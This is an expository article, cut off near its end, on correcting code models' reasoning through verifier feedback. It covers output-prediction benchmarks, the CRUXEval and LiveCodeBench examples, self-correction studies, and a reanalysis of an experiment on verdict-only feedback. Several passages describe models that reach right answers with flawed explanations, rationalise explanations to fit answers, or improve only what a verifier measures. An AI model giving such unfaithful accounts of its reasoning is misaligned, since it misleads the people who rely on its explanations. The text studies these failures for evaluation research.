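# Correcting a code model's flawed reasoning through repeated verifier feedback

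## Code reasoning, verifiers and feedback loops

A code model is a language model used to write, explain, repair or predict the behaviour of programs. A common way to deal with its mistakes is to put it in a loop with a verifier, which checks the model's work and reports the result. The model then revises, and the cycle repeats until the work passes or the loop reaches a set limit. The verifier can be almost anything that can check an answer, such as an interpreter (the software that runs a program), a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. A round is one attempt by the model and the verifier's response to it.

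Results are harder to judge when the feedback is meant to correct the model's reasoning, meaning its explanation of what a program does and why. After several rounds, a model may correct its answer, its explanation or both, and still fail on another program or on the same program with a different input. Most research has measured only whether the answer was corrected, not whether the explanation was or whether the model's understanding carries over to new cases.

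### Predicting what a program returns

Much of the research relies on output prediction. The model sees a short program and an input, and has to state what the program returns without running it. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, a benchmark for this task, give the following example, shown with its variables renamed for clarity:

```
def f(text):
    after_a = text.rstrip("a")
    after_e = after_a.rstrip("e")
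    return after_e
```

The question is what `f("xxxxaaee")` returns. The Python method `rstrip` removes the named letter from the right-hand end of a text until it reaches a different one. The first line of the body calls `rstrip("a")`, but the text ends in "e", so nothing is removed and `after_a` is still "xxxxaaee". The next line strips both copies of "e", and the last line returns the result, "xxxxaa". GPT-4, the strongest model in those early tests, predicted "xxxx", which the function would return if the two stripping lines were in the opposite order.

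An interpreter settles the answer at once. The explanation is open to checking too: each step in it corresponds to an operation with a definite result, so, as Gu and colleagues point out, a reader can pinpoint where the reasoning fails. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, chose the task for a feedback experiment because it is easy to check and automate, and because they take success at it to go closely with understanding what code means. (The mutations of their title are rewrites that change a program's text but not its behaviour.)

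Gu and colleagues argue that a good code model should be able to follow code as a strong programmer can, though they grant that nobody needs a language model for this because a Python interpreter does it perfectly. The interpreter also makes code useful for studying explanations, because it can provide a complete record of what happened to check an explanation against. Few other subjects offer such a record.

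This work repeatedly uses two benchmarks, CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. CRUXEval contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model Code Llama wrote them, and the researchers filtered out those with heavy arithmetic or long runs so that a person could work through each remaining function mentally. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) bases its output-prediction task on solutions that people submitted to the contest site LeetCode, with 479 samples covering 85 problems. Both benchmarks score a prediction by running the function and comparing outputs, without assessing the model's explanation.

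### Right answers for wrong reasons

Reasoning is sound when the explanation correctly describes the control flow (which lines run, in what order, how many times) and the data flow (what value each variable holds along the way) leading from the input to the output. It is flawed when a step is false or missing, whether or not the final answer is right. Answer and explanation can therefore combine in four ways, which the function above can illustrate with invented replies:

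| Answer | Explanation | A possible reply about `f("xxxxaaee")` |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | The first call finds no "a" at the end; the next removes both copies of "e"; the result is "xxxxaa". |
| Right | Flawed | Each call removes one letter from the end, whatever it is, so two letters go; the result is "xxxxaa". |
| Wrong | Sound | The trace is correct throughout, but the answer line reads "xxxxa". |
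| Wrong | Flawed | The first call removes the "e"s and the next removes the "a"s; the result is "xxxx". |

The troublesome reply is the one that pairs a right answer with a flawed explanation. Its rule happens to work on this input but fails on others. For "xxxxeee", the function returns "xxxx", while the rule gives "xxxxe". Orvalho and Kwiatkowska show a similar error by a real model, CodeGemma, a small open code model that was asked about a function that tests whether a text is the acronym of a list of words. CodeGemma correctly answered False, but the reason it gave was that every word began with "a" but the text began with "a".

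Sound explanations with wrong answers are a narrower category, mostly limited to slips in writing down the result. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's definition excludes them, because it counts reasoning as sound only if the output is correct. Gu and colleagues made a related observation that matters for feedback. Many of the failures they read were misstatements of things the model already seemed to know, and they expected these errors to be easier to repair than cases where the model never found the right approach.

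A verifier that sees only answers passes a right answer whether the reasoning behind it was sound or flawed. Some research on explanations also misses flawed reasoning that leads to right answers. For example, *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) compares models' traces with correct executions to find the first statement where they diverge, but the annotators examined only traces that ended in a failed prediction. The REval benchmark comes closer to addressing the problem. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it tests whether a model can predict which line runs next, whether a given line runs at all, what value a variable holds and what the program finally outputs, and it penalizes a model for getting a later question right after failing an earlier one.

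### The steps of the loop

For output prediction, a feedback loop runs like this:

1. The experimenter gives the model a program and an input, and asks it to complete an assertion such as `assert f("xxxxaaee") == ???` and to explain its reasoning.
2. The model replies with an answer and an explanation.
3. The verifier compares the answer with the program's real output.
4. If the two differ, the verifier sends feedback. Verdict-only feedback says that the answer is wrong and nothing more. Richer messages may include the correct output or point to the step that failed.
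5. The model writes a new answer and a new explanation.
6. The verifier checks again, and the rounds continue until a stopping rule ends them. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska stop at a correct answer, after five minutes, or after five rounds, by which point a model has typically got stuck on the same wrong answer.

The comparison at step 3 doesn't check the explanation, so a model that reaches the right answer for a bad reason in the second round exits the loop with that reason uncorrected. Several of the models in that experiment also wrote the answer before the explanation, so they could rationalise, building an explanation to fit an answer they had already given.

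### Outputs, explanations and programs

A feedback loop can revise a predicted output, an explanation or a program, and most of the evidence concerns programs. In an early and influential study, *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) had a model write a program, explain it line by line, and revise it using that explanation and any test results. In one example, the model translated a program from C++ into Python. A test expected the value 1, but the translated program returned 1.8 because dividing whole numbers with `/` drops the remainder in C++ and keeps the fraction in Python. The revision replaced `/` with Python's whole-number division, `//`. The method raised accuracy by up to 12% where tests were available, and by 2–3% on a database-query task without tests. The researchers allowed ten turns, but most successful repairs came within three. The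 accuracy scores count working programs, so they do not show whether the model's explanations were true.

Such results may not fully carry over to explanations, because a check establishes different things about a repaired program, a predicted output and an explanation. Tests can run a repaired program on inputs that the model never saw, so passing them is some evidence that the program handles new cases. A predicted output is a single value, and if the function returns only True or False, telling the model that its prediction is incorrect reveals the answer. An explanation is prose about a program that stays fixed, and it cannot be executed. Somebody has to read it or turn it into claims about particular lines and values that running the program can confirm or refute.

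Among the models that Jain and colleagues tested, those that were good at writing programs also tended to be good at repairing them and predicting their output. Scores for writing correlated at 0.98 with scores for repair and at 0.89 with scores for output prediction. Training can still improve one skill without improving another. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites CWM, a model whose training included recordings of Python programs as they ran. In an 8-billion-parameter version, adding those recordings raised output prediction on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. A model's success rate on program repair therefore does not reliably indicate its success rate on explanations.

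Research on improving programs offers a warning that also applies to correcting reasoning. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies with new experiments, found that much of the apparent benefit of several improvement techniques came from making more attempts. It compared these techniques, including self-refinement and a reviewing agent, with the plain method of generating several programs and keeping the one that a ranking rule prefers. With equal numbers of model calls, the plain method did as well or better in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on quality measures that the ranking rule did not itself optimise.

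A loop may also improve only what its feedback measures. When the feedback came from a static analyser, a tool that flags suspect code without running it, the loop beat the plain method only on the analyser's own count of issues, and a separate model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower. A loop that rewards correct outputs could similarly improve the outputs while the explanations stay the same or get worse.

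### Outside feedback and self-correction

A verifier normally gives the model new information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for asking a model to review its work without any, and reports that this usually made the answers worse. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of self-review, but rose to 97.5% when the experimenters used the true answers to decide when to stop. The models could not reliably judge their own reasoning and, without the true answers to stop them, kept replacing right answers with wrong ones.

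Later surveys largely agree. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) reports that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback exists, but finds no earlier study that showed prompted self-feedback succeeding on general tasks. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) give the design rule "no external signal, no reliable improvement" and rank feedback signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's self-assessment at the bottom.

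That claim is a little too strong for current models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found gains from unaided revision on most tasks. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where revision removed about 66% of errors on average. Revision made right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of all cases on these puzzles, compared with up to 13.25% on harder reasoning tests. The paper did not test code. Output prediction probably lacks the puzzles' advantage of easy checking, because the only general way to check a predicted output by reasoning alone is to trace the program again.

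Whether a model corrects an error also depends on where the error appears to come from. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) documents a blind spot in which models often fail to correct errors in their own output but correct identical errors that come from outside. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the blind-spot rate averages 64.5% across fourteen open models, and appending the word "Wait" cuts it by 89.3%. A verifier's "incorrect" may therefore work partly by making the model look again, regardless of the information in the message.

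Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that shows what is at stake in the choice between the two procedures. Let *A* be the share of answers that are right before revision. Let *r* be the recovery rate, the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and *h* the harm rate, the share of initially right answers that become wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *r* − *A* × *h*.

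When Llama-3.1-70B reconsidered its answers to a set of yes/no reading questions, it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because about 89% of its initial answers were right, so it lost more right answers than it gained.

With an accurate verifier, the loop never reopens a right answer, so *h* is zero and accuracy cannot fall. That would hold even for a model that responded to every "incorrect" with a new guess. A few guesses would be right, so the recovery rate would rise with each round even though the model understood the program no better.

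## An experiment with five rounds of feedback

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska ran the feedback loop described above on output prediction, then had experts read the explanations that came with the correct answers. The first version of the study appeared in May 2025 and covered six models; the current version, from 2026, covers nine. All feedback was verdict-only, so no model ever saw the correct output. The published table can be used to calculate how often a bare "incorrect" leads a model to both a right answer and a sound explanation. This calculation changes which models feedback appears to help.

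### How the experiment worked

The first prompt opened with "Simulate the Execution". It asked the model to write the output between two tags and explain its reasoning in at most 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The prompt included one example, about adding up even numbers, which showed the format of an answer but gave the model no sample explanation to follow.

After a wrong answer, the next message began with "Your previous output prediction was INCORRECT! Try again." It then repeated the instructions and the example, and included a request to explain the new prediction. The only new information was that the predicted output was wrong. The message didn't refer to the earlier explanation or include a request to look for a faulty step in it.

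Orvalho and Kwiatkowska class six of the nine models as trained for code: CodeGemma from Google, GraniteCode from IBM, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder from Alibaba, Mistral, and SemCoder, whose developers trained it to describe a program's execution in words. They included Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model from Meta, for comparison. The last two, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3, are commercial models available only through paid access.

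Only six of the nine models are useful for studying feedback. Mistral and SemCoder do not support a second message, so they had a single attempt at each program. Gemini 3 answered almost everything correctly on the first attempt, which left almost nothing to correct.

The programs were the 479 output-prediction samples in LiveCodeBench. Experts then judged the explanation behind every correct answer, with three blind labels per explanation. The eight models other than Qwen2.5-Coder produced almost 2,100 of these explanations. The researchers did not do the same for CRUXEval because its 800 programs would have required too much reading.

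Correct answers fell into three groups: those the model reached on the first attempt with sound reasoning, those it reached after feedback with sound reasoning, and those it reached with flawed reasoning, which the paper also calls correct guesses. Nobody labelled the explanations behind wrong answers, so the study has no record of any case where feedback improved the explanation but the answer stayed wrong.

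### Right answers and the reasoning behind them

The table below gives the results. The figures for eight models are the current ones, from the seminar talk *From Brittle LLM Code Reasoning to MaxSAT-Based Verified Repairs* (Orvalho, 2026). The row for Qwen2.5-Coder comes from the first version of the study, which Orvalho and Kwiatkowska presented in Oxford in May 2025. The last three columns are shares of each model's correct answers, so they add up to 100% apart from rounding.

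| Model | Correct by the end (% of programs) | Flawed reasoning (% of correct) | Sound, after feedback (% of correct) | Sound, first attempt (% of correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 32.6 | 50.0 | no feedback | 50.0 |
| CodeGemma | 33.2 | 44.7 | 3.8 | 51.6 |
| GraniteCode | 34.9 | 43.1 | 13.8 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6 | 55.1 | 18.9 | 25.9 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 16.1 | no feedback | 83.9 |
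| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (first version) | 62.0 | 12.8 | 8.8 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 |

More than half of Llama 3.2's correct answers came with a flawed explanation. It gave the right output for 38.6% of the programs, but both the right output and a sound explanation for only about 17%. For GPT-5.2 the two figures are almost the same, because experts found just one flawed explanation among its correct answers. The paper's abstract gives the flawed share for models trained on code as 10% to 50%. The older open models fall within that range, but Qwen3-Coder is below it, at 3.0%.

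Accuracy and soundness don't increase together. Qwen3-Coder gave the wrong output for half of the programs, but when it was right, its explanation was nearly always sound. Llama 3.2 was right less often than SemCoder, but that gap is too small to account for the difference in their explanations. SemCoder produced a right answer with a sound explanation for about 193 programs in one attempt, while Llama 3.2 did so for about 83 with up to five attempts. The choice of model mattered far more here than whether it had a feedback loop.

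In the first version of the paper, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska suggest that SemCoder may have had a slightly larger flawed share than Qwen2.5-Coder because it could not refine its answers through feedback. The loop's design makes that unlikely. A right answer ends the loop even if its explanation is flawed, so feedback can lower the flawed share only by adding new sound answers. Without the roughly 26 sound answers that Qwen2.5-Coder added after feedback, its flawed share would have been at most 14.0%, still below SemCoder's 16.1%.

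### How many errors did the models correct?

According to the paper's introduction, interactive querying increased the rate of sound reasoning by 14% in models trained for code and by 19% in Llama 3.2. These figures match the entries for GraniteCode and Llama 3.2 in the fourth column of the table. They are the share of a model's correct answers that came late and with a sound explanation, not improvements on an earlier score.

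That proportion is a poor guide to how well feedback works, because it depends on how many answers were right to begin with. For example, suppose two models each answer 100 questions. The weak model starts with 10 right answers and corrects 5 of its 90 errors, while the strong model starts with 90 and corrects 5 of its 10 errors. Late corrections make up 33% of the weak model's correct answers and only 5% of the strong model's, even though the strong model fixed half of its errors and the weak one fixed one in eighteen.

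The recovery rate avoids this problem because it is a share of the initial errors. Since the experts also judged the explanations, it makes sense to count only recoveries with a sound explanation. Call this the sound recovery rate. To compute it, let

- *F* be the number of programs that the model never got right,
- *S* the number it got right after feedback with a sound explanation, and
- *U* the number it got right with a flawed explanation.

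Every program in *F* and *S* began with a wrong answer. The programs in *U* are the difficulty, because the table does not separate flawed answers that were right at the first attempt from flawed answers that became right later. If all of them were right at the first attempt, the model began with *F* + *S* errors. If all of them came later, it began with *F* + *S* + *U*. So

*S* / (*F* + *S* + *U*) ≤ sound recovery rate ≤ *S* / (*F* + *S*).

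GPT-5.2 was right on 467 of 479 programs (97.5%) and never right on the other 12. Of the 467, 40 (8.6%) were sound corrections after feedback and 1 (0.2%) was a flawed one. The model therefore began with 52 or 53 errors and soundly corrected 40 of them, or about 76%.

Llama 3.2 got 185 programs right (38.6%) and never got the other 294 right. Of the 185 correct answers, 35 (18.9%) were sound corrections and 102 (55.1%) had flawed reasoning. At best, the model recovered soundly from 35 of 329 errors (10.6%) if none of the flawed answers came after feedback, or from 35 of 431 (8.1%) if all of them did.

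The same calculation for all six models gives the following, with counts worked back from the rounded percentages:

| Model | Never right (*F*) | Right after feedback, sound (*S*) | Right, flawed (*U*) | Sound recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 320 | 6 | 71 | 1.5–1.8% |
| GraniteCode | 312 | 23 | 72 | 5.7–6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 294 | 35 | 102 | 8.1–10.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 237 | 4 | 7 | 1.6–1.7% |
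| Qwen2.5-Coder (first version) | 182 | 26 | 38 | 10.6–12.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 40 | 1 | 75.5–76.9% |

GPT-5.2 recovered soundly from about three quarters of its errors, while no open model did so for more than about one in eight. These rates don't support Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's interpretation that weaker models benefit most from feedback. GPT-5.2 also had the largest gain in programs answered correctly and explained soundly, with 40 more against 35 more for Llama 3.2, although it had far fewer errors to correct. The pattern doesn't hold consistently even on the paper's own measure, since CodeGemma had the lowest accuracy of the models that received feedback, yet only 3.8% of its correct answers were sound corrections.

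Stronger models may not always make better use of a verdict. Qwen3-Coder was more accurate than Llama 3.2 and explained its correct answers much better, yet it corrected almost none of its errors. The published figures don't show whether it kept repeating the same wrong outputs, produced different wrong ones or ran out of time.

The models were also correcting different mistakes. GPT-5.2 answered about 89% of the programs correctly at first, and some of its 52 or so errors may have been slips that a second pass would catch. Llama 3.2 failed on hundreds of programs, probably including many that it could not trace at all. To find out which model uses feedback better, one would have to compare them on programs that both got wrong at first. GPT-5.2's rate is also based on few cases. If the errors were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 64% to 86%, and the true uncertainty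 is probably larger because the 479 samples come from only 85 contest problems. Neither caveat brings GPT-5.2's rate close to the open models' rates.

Those open-model rates look fairly stable. The numbers of correct answers for several models differ between the first version and the current one, so at least some of the data seem to be new. The calculation gives upper limits of 9.0% for Llama 3.2, 7.1% for GraniteCode and 2.3% for CodeGemma when applied to the figures that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska presented in 2025. All three are within two percentage points of the current values.

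The missing information about flawed answers also makes it unclear how often feedback corrected an answer without correcting the explanation. If all 102 of Llama 3.2's flawed answers had correct outputs from the start, feedback corrected 35 outputs, all with sound explanations. If all 102 outputs became correct later, feedback corrected 137 outputs, about 32% of the initial errors, and roughly three quarters of those corrections had flawed explanations. A record of the round in which each correct answer appeared would show how many of the 102 came after feedback.

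### The published exchanges

The paper prints several of the exchanges in full. They are worth reading closely because the recovery rates above depend on the experts' judgement of what counts as sound reasoning.

The main example is a function called `minPossibleSum`, from a LeetCode problem. It collects distinct positive whole numbers until it has `n` of them, skipping any number that would add up to `target` with one already collected, and returns their sum. With its variables renamed for clarity, it looks like this:

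```
def minPossibleSum(n, target):
    candidate = 1
    chosen = {1}
    while len(chosen) < n:
        candidate += 1
        if target - candidate not in chosen:
            chosen.add(candidate)
    return sum(chosen)
```

The question was what `minPossibleSum(1, 1)` returns. The set `chosen` starts with one element and `n` is 1, so the loop condition, 1 < 1, is false. The loop never runs, and the function returns 1.

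Qwen2.5-Coder first answered 3. It wrongly explained that the loop would run once because `n` is 1, as if `n` were the number of repetitions. It then traced the loop body quite carefully, raising the candidate to 2, finding that −1 was not in the set, adding 2 to the set, and summing 1 and 2. It said the loop ended because the set's length was now `n`, but by its own account the set held two numbers and `n` was 1. This contradiction might have exposed the earlier error.

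After the "INCORRECT" message, the model wrote that there seemed to be a misunderstanding in the explanation, though the feedback had not mentioned one. It went back to the loop condition, noted that 1 < 1 is false, concluded that the loop does not run, and answered 1. This is a real correction, because the model found and replaced the faulty step, and the new answer follows from the new step.

In the same reply as shown in the slides for Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's 2025 talk, the loop runs once *because* 1 < 1 is false, and then adds nothing. The paper and Orvalho's 2026 slides both have "does not run". The 2025 slide may contain a copying error, but if it preserves what the model wrote, the revised explanation contradicted itself and was not fully sound. According to the paper, the correction also did not hold when the researchers gave one variable in the program a meaningless name, and Qwen2.5-Coder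 failed on that version through all five rounds.

GPT-5.2's published correction is about a function called `maxStrength` and the numbers −4, −5 and −4. After a wrong first answer, the model compared the products of possible groups of each size. The best single number is −4, the best pair is −5 and −4 with a product of 20, and all three give −80. The answer is 20, and the model's explanation supports it.

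The other two corrections that the paper presents as sound both contain mistakes.

One example is Llama 3.2's reply about `numberOfPoints`, a function that takes a list of ranges, puts every whole number they cover into a set, and returns the size of the set. For the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8, the set contains 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the answer is 7. Llama 3.2 first answered 8. Its explanation described the procedure correctly, including both ranges and the fact that the set keeps only unique numbers, but it got the count wrong. After feedback it answered 7, but its explanation listed only six points and so didn't support that answer. The model may have miscounted the list and reached the right number by chance, or it may have moved from the rejected 8 to the number next to it.

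GraniteCode's correction is worse. It concerns `isAcronym`, which joins the first letters of a list of words and checks whether the result equals a given text. The words were "an" and "apple" and the text was "a". The joined letters are "aa", not "a", so the function returns False. GraniteCode first answered True, giving as its reason that the first letters of the words are "a". Both words do begin with "a", but its reasoning left out the step that joins the two letters.

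In its second reply, GraniteCode answered False. It repeated its general description of the function word for word and changed only the passage about this input, where it now wrongly gave the first letters of the two words as "an". The feedback had corrected the answer but made a partly correct explanation worse. Since the function returns only True or False, the verdict that the first answer was wrong also revealed the right one.

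The experts' labels for other replies make this harder to excuse. The paper illustrates flawed reasoning with Mistral's reply to the same problem, using a differently written solution but the same words and text. Mistral answered False, reasoning wrongly that the first letter of "apple" is not "a". The paper classes this as a correct guess based on flawed reasoning, as it does CodeGemma's reply, described earlier. Mistral and GraniteCode both made a false statement about the first letters of two short words and reached the same correct output, so it is hard to find a standard by which one explanation is flawed and the other sound.

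Two of the four corrections that the paper prints as successes are flawed by its own definition. Four examples can't give an error rate for the labels, and the researchers picked these as illustrations. That choice is also a reason for concern, because one would expect illustrations to be clear cases. Collecting three labels per explanation protects against one careless reader, but it helps less if all the readers tend to be generous towards an explanation that reaches the right answer, and the experts judged only explanations that did. If such generosity was common, the open models' sound recovery rates are even lower than the table suggests.

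### Limits of the experiment

The experiment has no control group in which models retry independently without being told that their answer was wrong, so readers can't tell how much the feedback contributed. Four independent retries would produce GPT-5.2's recovery rate if each had a 31% chance of success, and Llama 3.2's if each had a chance of just under 3%. The results also combine all corrections made after the first attempt, so they don't show whether the rounds after the second corrected any more answers.

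Another problem is contamination, in which a model may have seen the test material during training. LiveCodeBench appeared in 2024, with problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 date from the end of 2025. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that these two models and Qwen3-Coder may have trained on the benchmark or on overlapping data, whereas most of the open models came out before the benchmark.

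Jain and colleagues found evidence of this risk when they built LiveCodeBench, which dates its problems so that researchers can test each model only on problems newer than its training data. GPT-4o's scores dropped on LeetCode problems released from November 2023, when its training data ended, and two other models showed similar drops. Those drops were in writing programs and in predicting test results from a problem's description, which are different tasks from tracing given code. Testing only on newer problems would still have been useful here, and it would have ruled out every problem in the set for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

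Gemini 3's scores are consistent with the suspected contamination but don't confirm it. According to Orvalho, it got 100% on LiveCodeBench but 76.8% on CRUXEval, whose functions are short. Llama 3.2 also did worse on CRUXEval, by about 12 points, so some of Gemini 3's 23-point gap probably comes from differences between the two benchmarks. Among the recovery rates, contamination matters most for GPT-5.2's. If its training data included a problem and its solution, it may correct an output partly from memory, which would widen its lead over the older models for reasons unrelated to feedback.

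The accounts of the experiment also disagree in places. The paper contradicts itself by listing SemCoder among the models that cannot take a second message and saying elsewhere that it failed on the renamed version of `minPossibleSum` "even after five rounds of interactive feedback". In the 2026 slides, Orvalho shows the same renamed function and names GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 as the models that failed on it, without mentioning rounds. The paper gives a time limit of five minutes, while the slides from both talks give 90 seconds. If the shorter limit applied to a whole exchange, a slow model might have run out of time before the fifth round.

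None of this obviously affects the main figures, but the renamed function is the paper's most vivid example of a correction that failed to carry over, and it is unclear which models the example describes. Newer models have also superseded all nine. The open models were small systems from 2024 and 2025, so their low recovery rates may not hold for current models. GPT-5.2 is the closest to current systems, but it made so few mistakes on these programs that a new study would need harder programs to measure how well such a model responds to being told it is wrong.

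## What the verifier tells the model

In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's experiment, the verifier's feedback indicated only that the models' answers were wrong, though it could have included more. An interpreter that rejects a predicted output has already computed the correct one, and a test suite that rejects a program has found an input on which the program fails. A person or another model can also explain the mistake.

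*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that illustrates the options. The bug was in a program for a contest problem whose solution was a list of numbers that met certain requirements, such as a minimum of 5 over the first three positions. The program recorded the required minimum for each position and used 0 to mean no requirement, but 0 was also a legal required minimum. Given a single position with a required minimum of 0, the program ignored the requirement and printed −1, although the list containing just 0 was a valid answer.

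The table lists what a verifier could report about this program and about the wrong prediction "xxxx" for the `rstrip` function in the first section.

| Feedback | Wrong prediction of `f("xxxxaaee")` | Faulty contest program |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "xxxx" is wrong. | The program fails a test. |
| Failing test | Not applicable, because the question has only one input. | With one position and a required minimum of 0, it prints −1. |
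| Correct output | The function returns "xxxxaa". | On that input, it should print 0. |
| Written diagnosis | The first call removes nothing, because the text ends in "e". | The code treats a required minimum of 0 as no requirement. |

The correct output gives away far more in output prediction than in program repair. It is the whole answer to an output-prediction question, so the model only has to work out the explanation. For a faulty program, it gives the right result for one input, and the model still has to find the repair. In output prediction, a diagnosis can show the model where its reasoning failed without giving the answer. For example, a model told that the first call removes nothing still has to trace the second call.

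### How much a verdict is worth

Suppose a question has *k* possible outputs and the model considers them all equally likely. After a wrong answer, the word "incorrect" leaves *k* − 1 possibilities, so the next guess is right with probability 1/(*k* − 1). A model that makes *m* further guesses without repeating itself finds the answer with probability *m*/(*k* − 1), up to a maximum of 1. The last column of the table gives the share of the initial uncertainty, measured in bits, that the verdict removes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

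| Possible outputs | Next guess right | Right within four more guesses | Uncertainty removed by one "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true or false) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 11% | 44% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

For a true-or-false question, the verdict gives the answer away. For an integer that could be almost anything, it says next to nothing.

Real models assign different probabilities to different outputs, so a verdict helps some models more than others. If a model gives its first answer a probability of *a* and the correct output a probability of *c*, then ruling out the first answer raises the probability of the correct one to *c*/(1 − *a*). For example, a model might put 60% on 8, 30% on 7 and the rest elsewhere. If 7 is correct, the verdict "incorrect" on 8 raises the probability of 7 from 30% to 75%. If the correct output started at 1%, the same verdict would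 raise it only to 2.5%. A verdict therefore helps most when the correct output was already a strong second choice. This could explain part of GPT-5.2's lead over the open models, even if GPT-5.2 did not find the step where it went wrong.

Corrected answers to yes-or-no questions are weak evidence of corrected reasoning for the same reason. If one in ten of a model's initial errors were on such questions, it could correct at least 10% of its errors without any tracing, just by switching those answers. That is about as high as Llama 3.2's sound recovery rate. Llama 3.2's explanations also had to be judged sound to count, but the experts accepted GraniteCode's reply about `isAcronym`, so this requirement is only a limited safeguard. An experiment on verdict-only feedback should report questions with two possible outputs separately, or at least compare its recovery rate with the rate expected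 from guessing.

### A verdict or just a second look?

A verdict may help partly because it prompts the model to look at its answer again. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) separated that benefit from the value of the feedback itself. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests about software, mathematics and logic, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them, for example by reversing a condition or deleting an essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve the damaged answers with different amounts of help. A stronger model judged whether the planted error was gone.

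| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second look did most of the work. Telling the models that something was wrong added 3.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10.3 for Qwen3-8B, about a third of what full instructions added in each case. (The paper's text gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with full instructions, but the gain is similar.)

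Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B used feedback about equally well, measured by the share of errors they fixed among those that remained after an unaided second look. With the bare verdict, Gemini 3 Flash fixed about 25% of these errors and Qwen3-8B about 20%. With full instructions, they fixed 68% and 62%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, benefits far more from feedback. That is true in percentage points, but Qwen3-8B also had many more errors left to fix.

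The second look may be less effective in an ordinary feedback loop, where a model revises its own attempt and may have the blind spot that *Self-Correction Bench* documents. Here both models revised answers that o3 had written, although Gemini 3 Flash had planted the errors in them. Those answers were also good apart from the planted errors, but a model that cannot trace a program may have nothing sound to return to.

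The same experiment shows why a model is a poor substitute for an outside verifier. The researchers took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better. It chose the fixed one in 80.9% of cases when Qwen3-8B had written the revisions, but in only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash had. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B. It picked the fixed one 87.7% of the time for errors that it could also fix unaided and 72.2% of the time for errors that it could fix only with feedback, so a model that checks its own work is least reliable on the errors it most needs help with.

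Feedback from real conversations produced gains of a similar size, from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. These figures are less reliable because the automatic judgements of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on this material, though they agreed closely on the planted errors.

### Failing code, test results and a placebo

When a model repairs a program after feedback, the feedback may have helped, or the model may have benefited only from another attempt. Even a longer prompt with a list of bullet points can change what a model writes. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (June 2026), İşcan tried to separate these effects with a placebo, as in medicine.

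The three models were very small, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their weights did not change. Each of the 290 cases paired a model with a Python task on which eight earlier attempts by that model had all failed the visible tests. In every condition the model got four new attempts, and a case counted as solved if at least one passed both the visible tests and a hidden set. The instruction in the table reads "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution."

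| What the prompt added to the task | Cases solved | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh start) | 26 | 9.0% |
| The instruction | 23 | 7.9% |
| The instruction and the failing code | 8 | 2.8% |
| Failed tests | 15 | 5.2% |
| The instruction, the failing code and failed tests | 26 | 9.0% |
| The instruction, the failing code and a placebo | 11 | 3.8% |

The failed tests were up to six counterexamples, each an input with the result the program should have given. The placebo replaced them with the same number of general statements about what a good solution requires, none of which mentioned the task.

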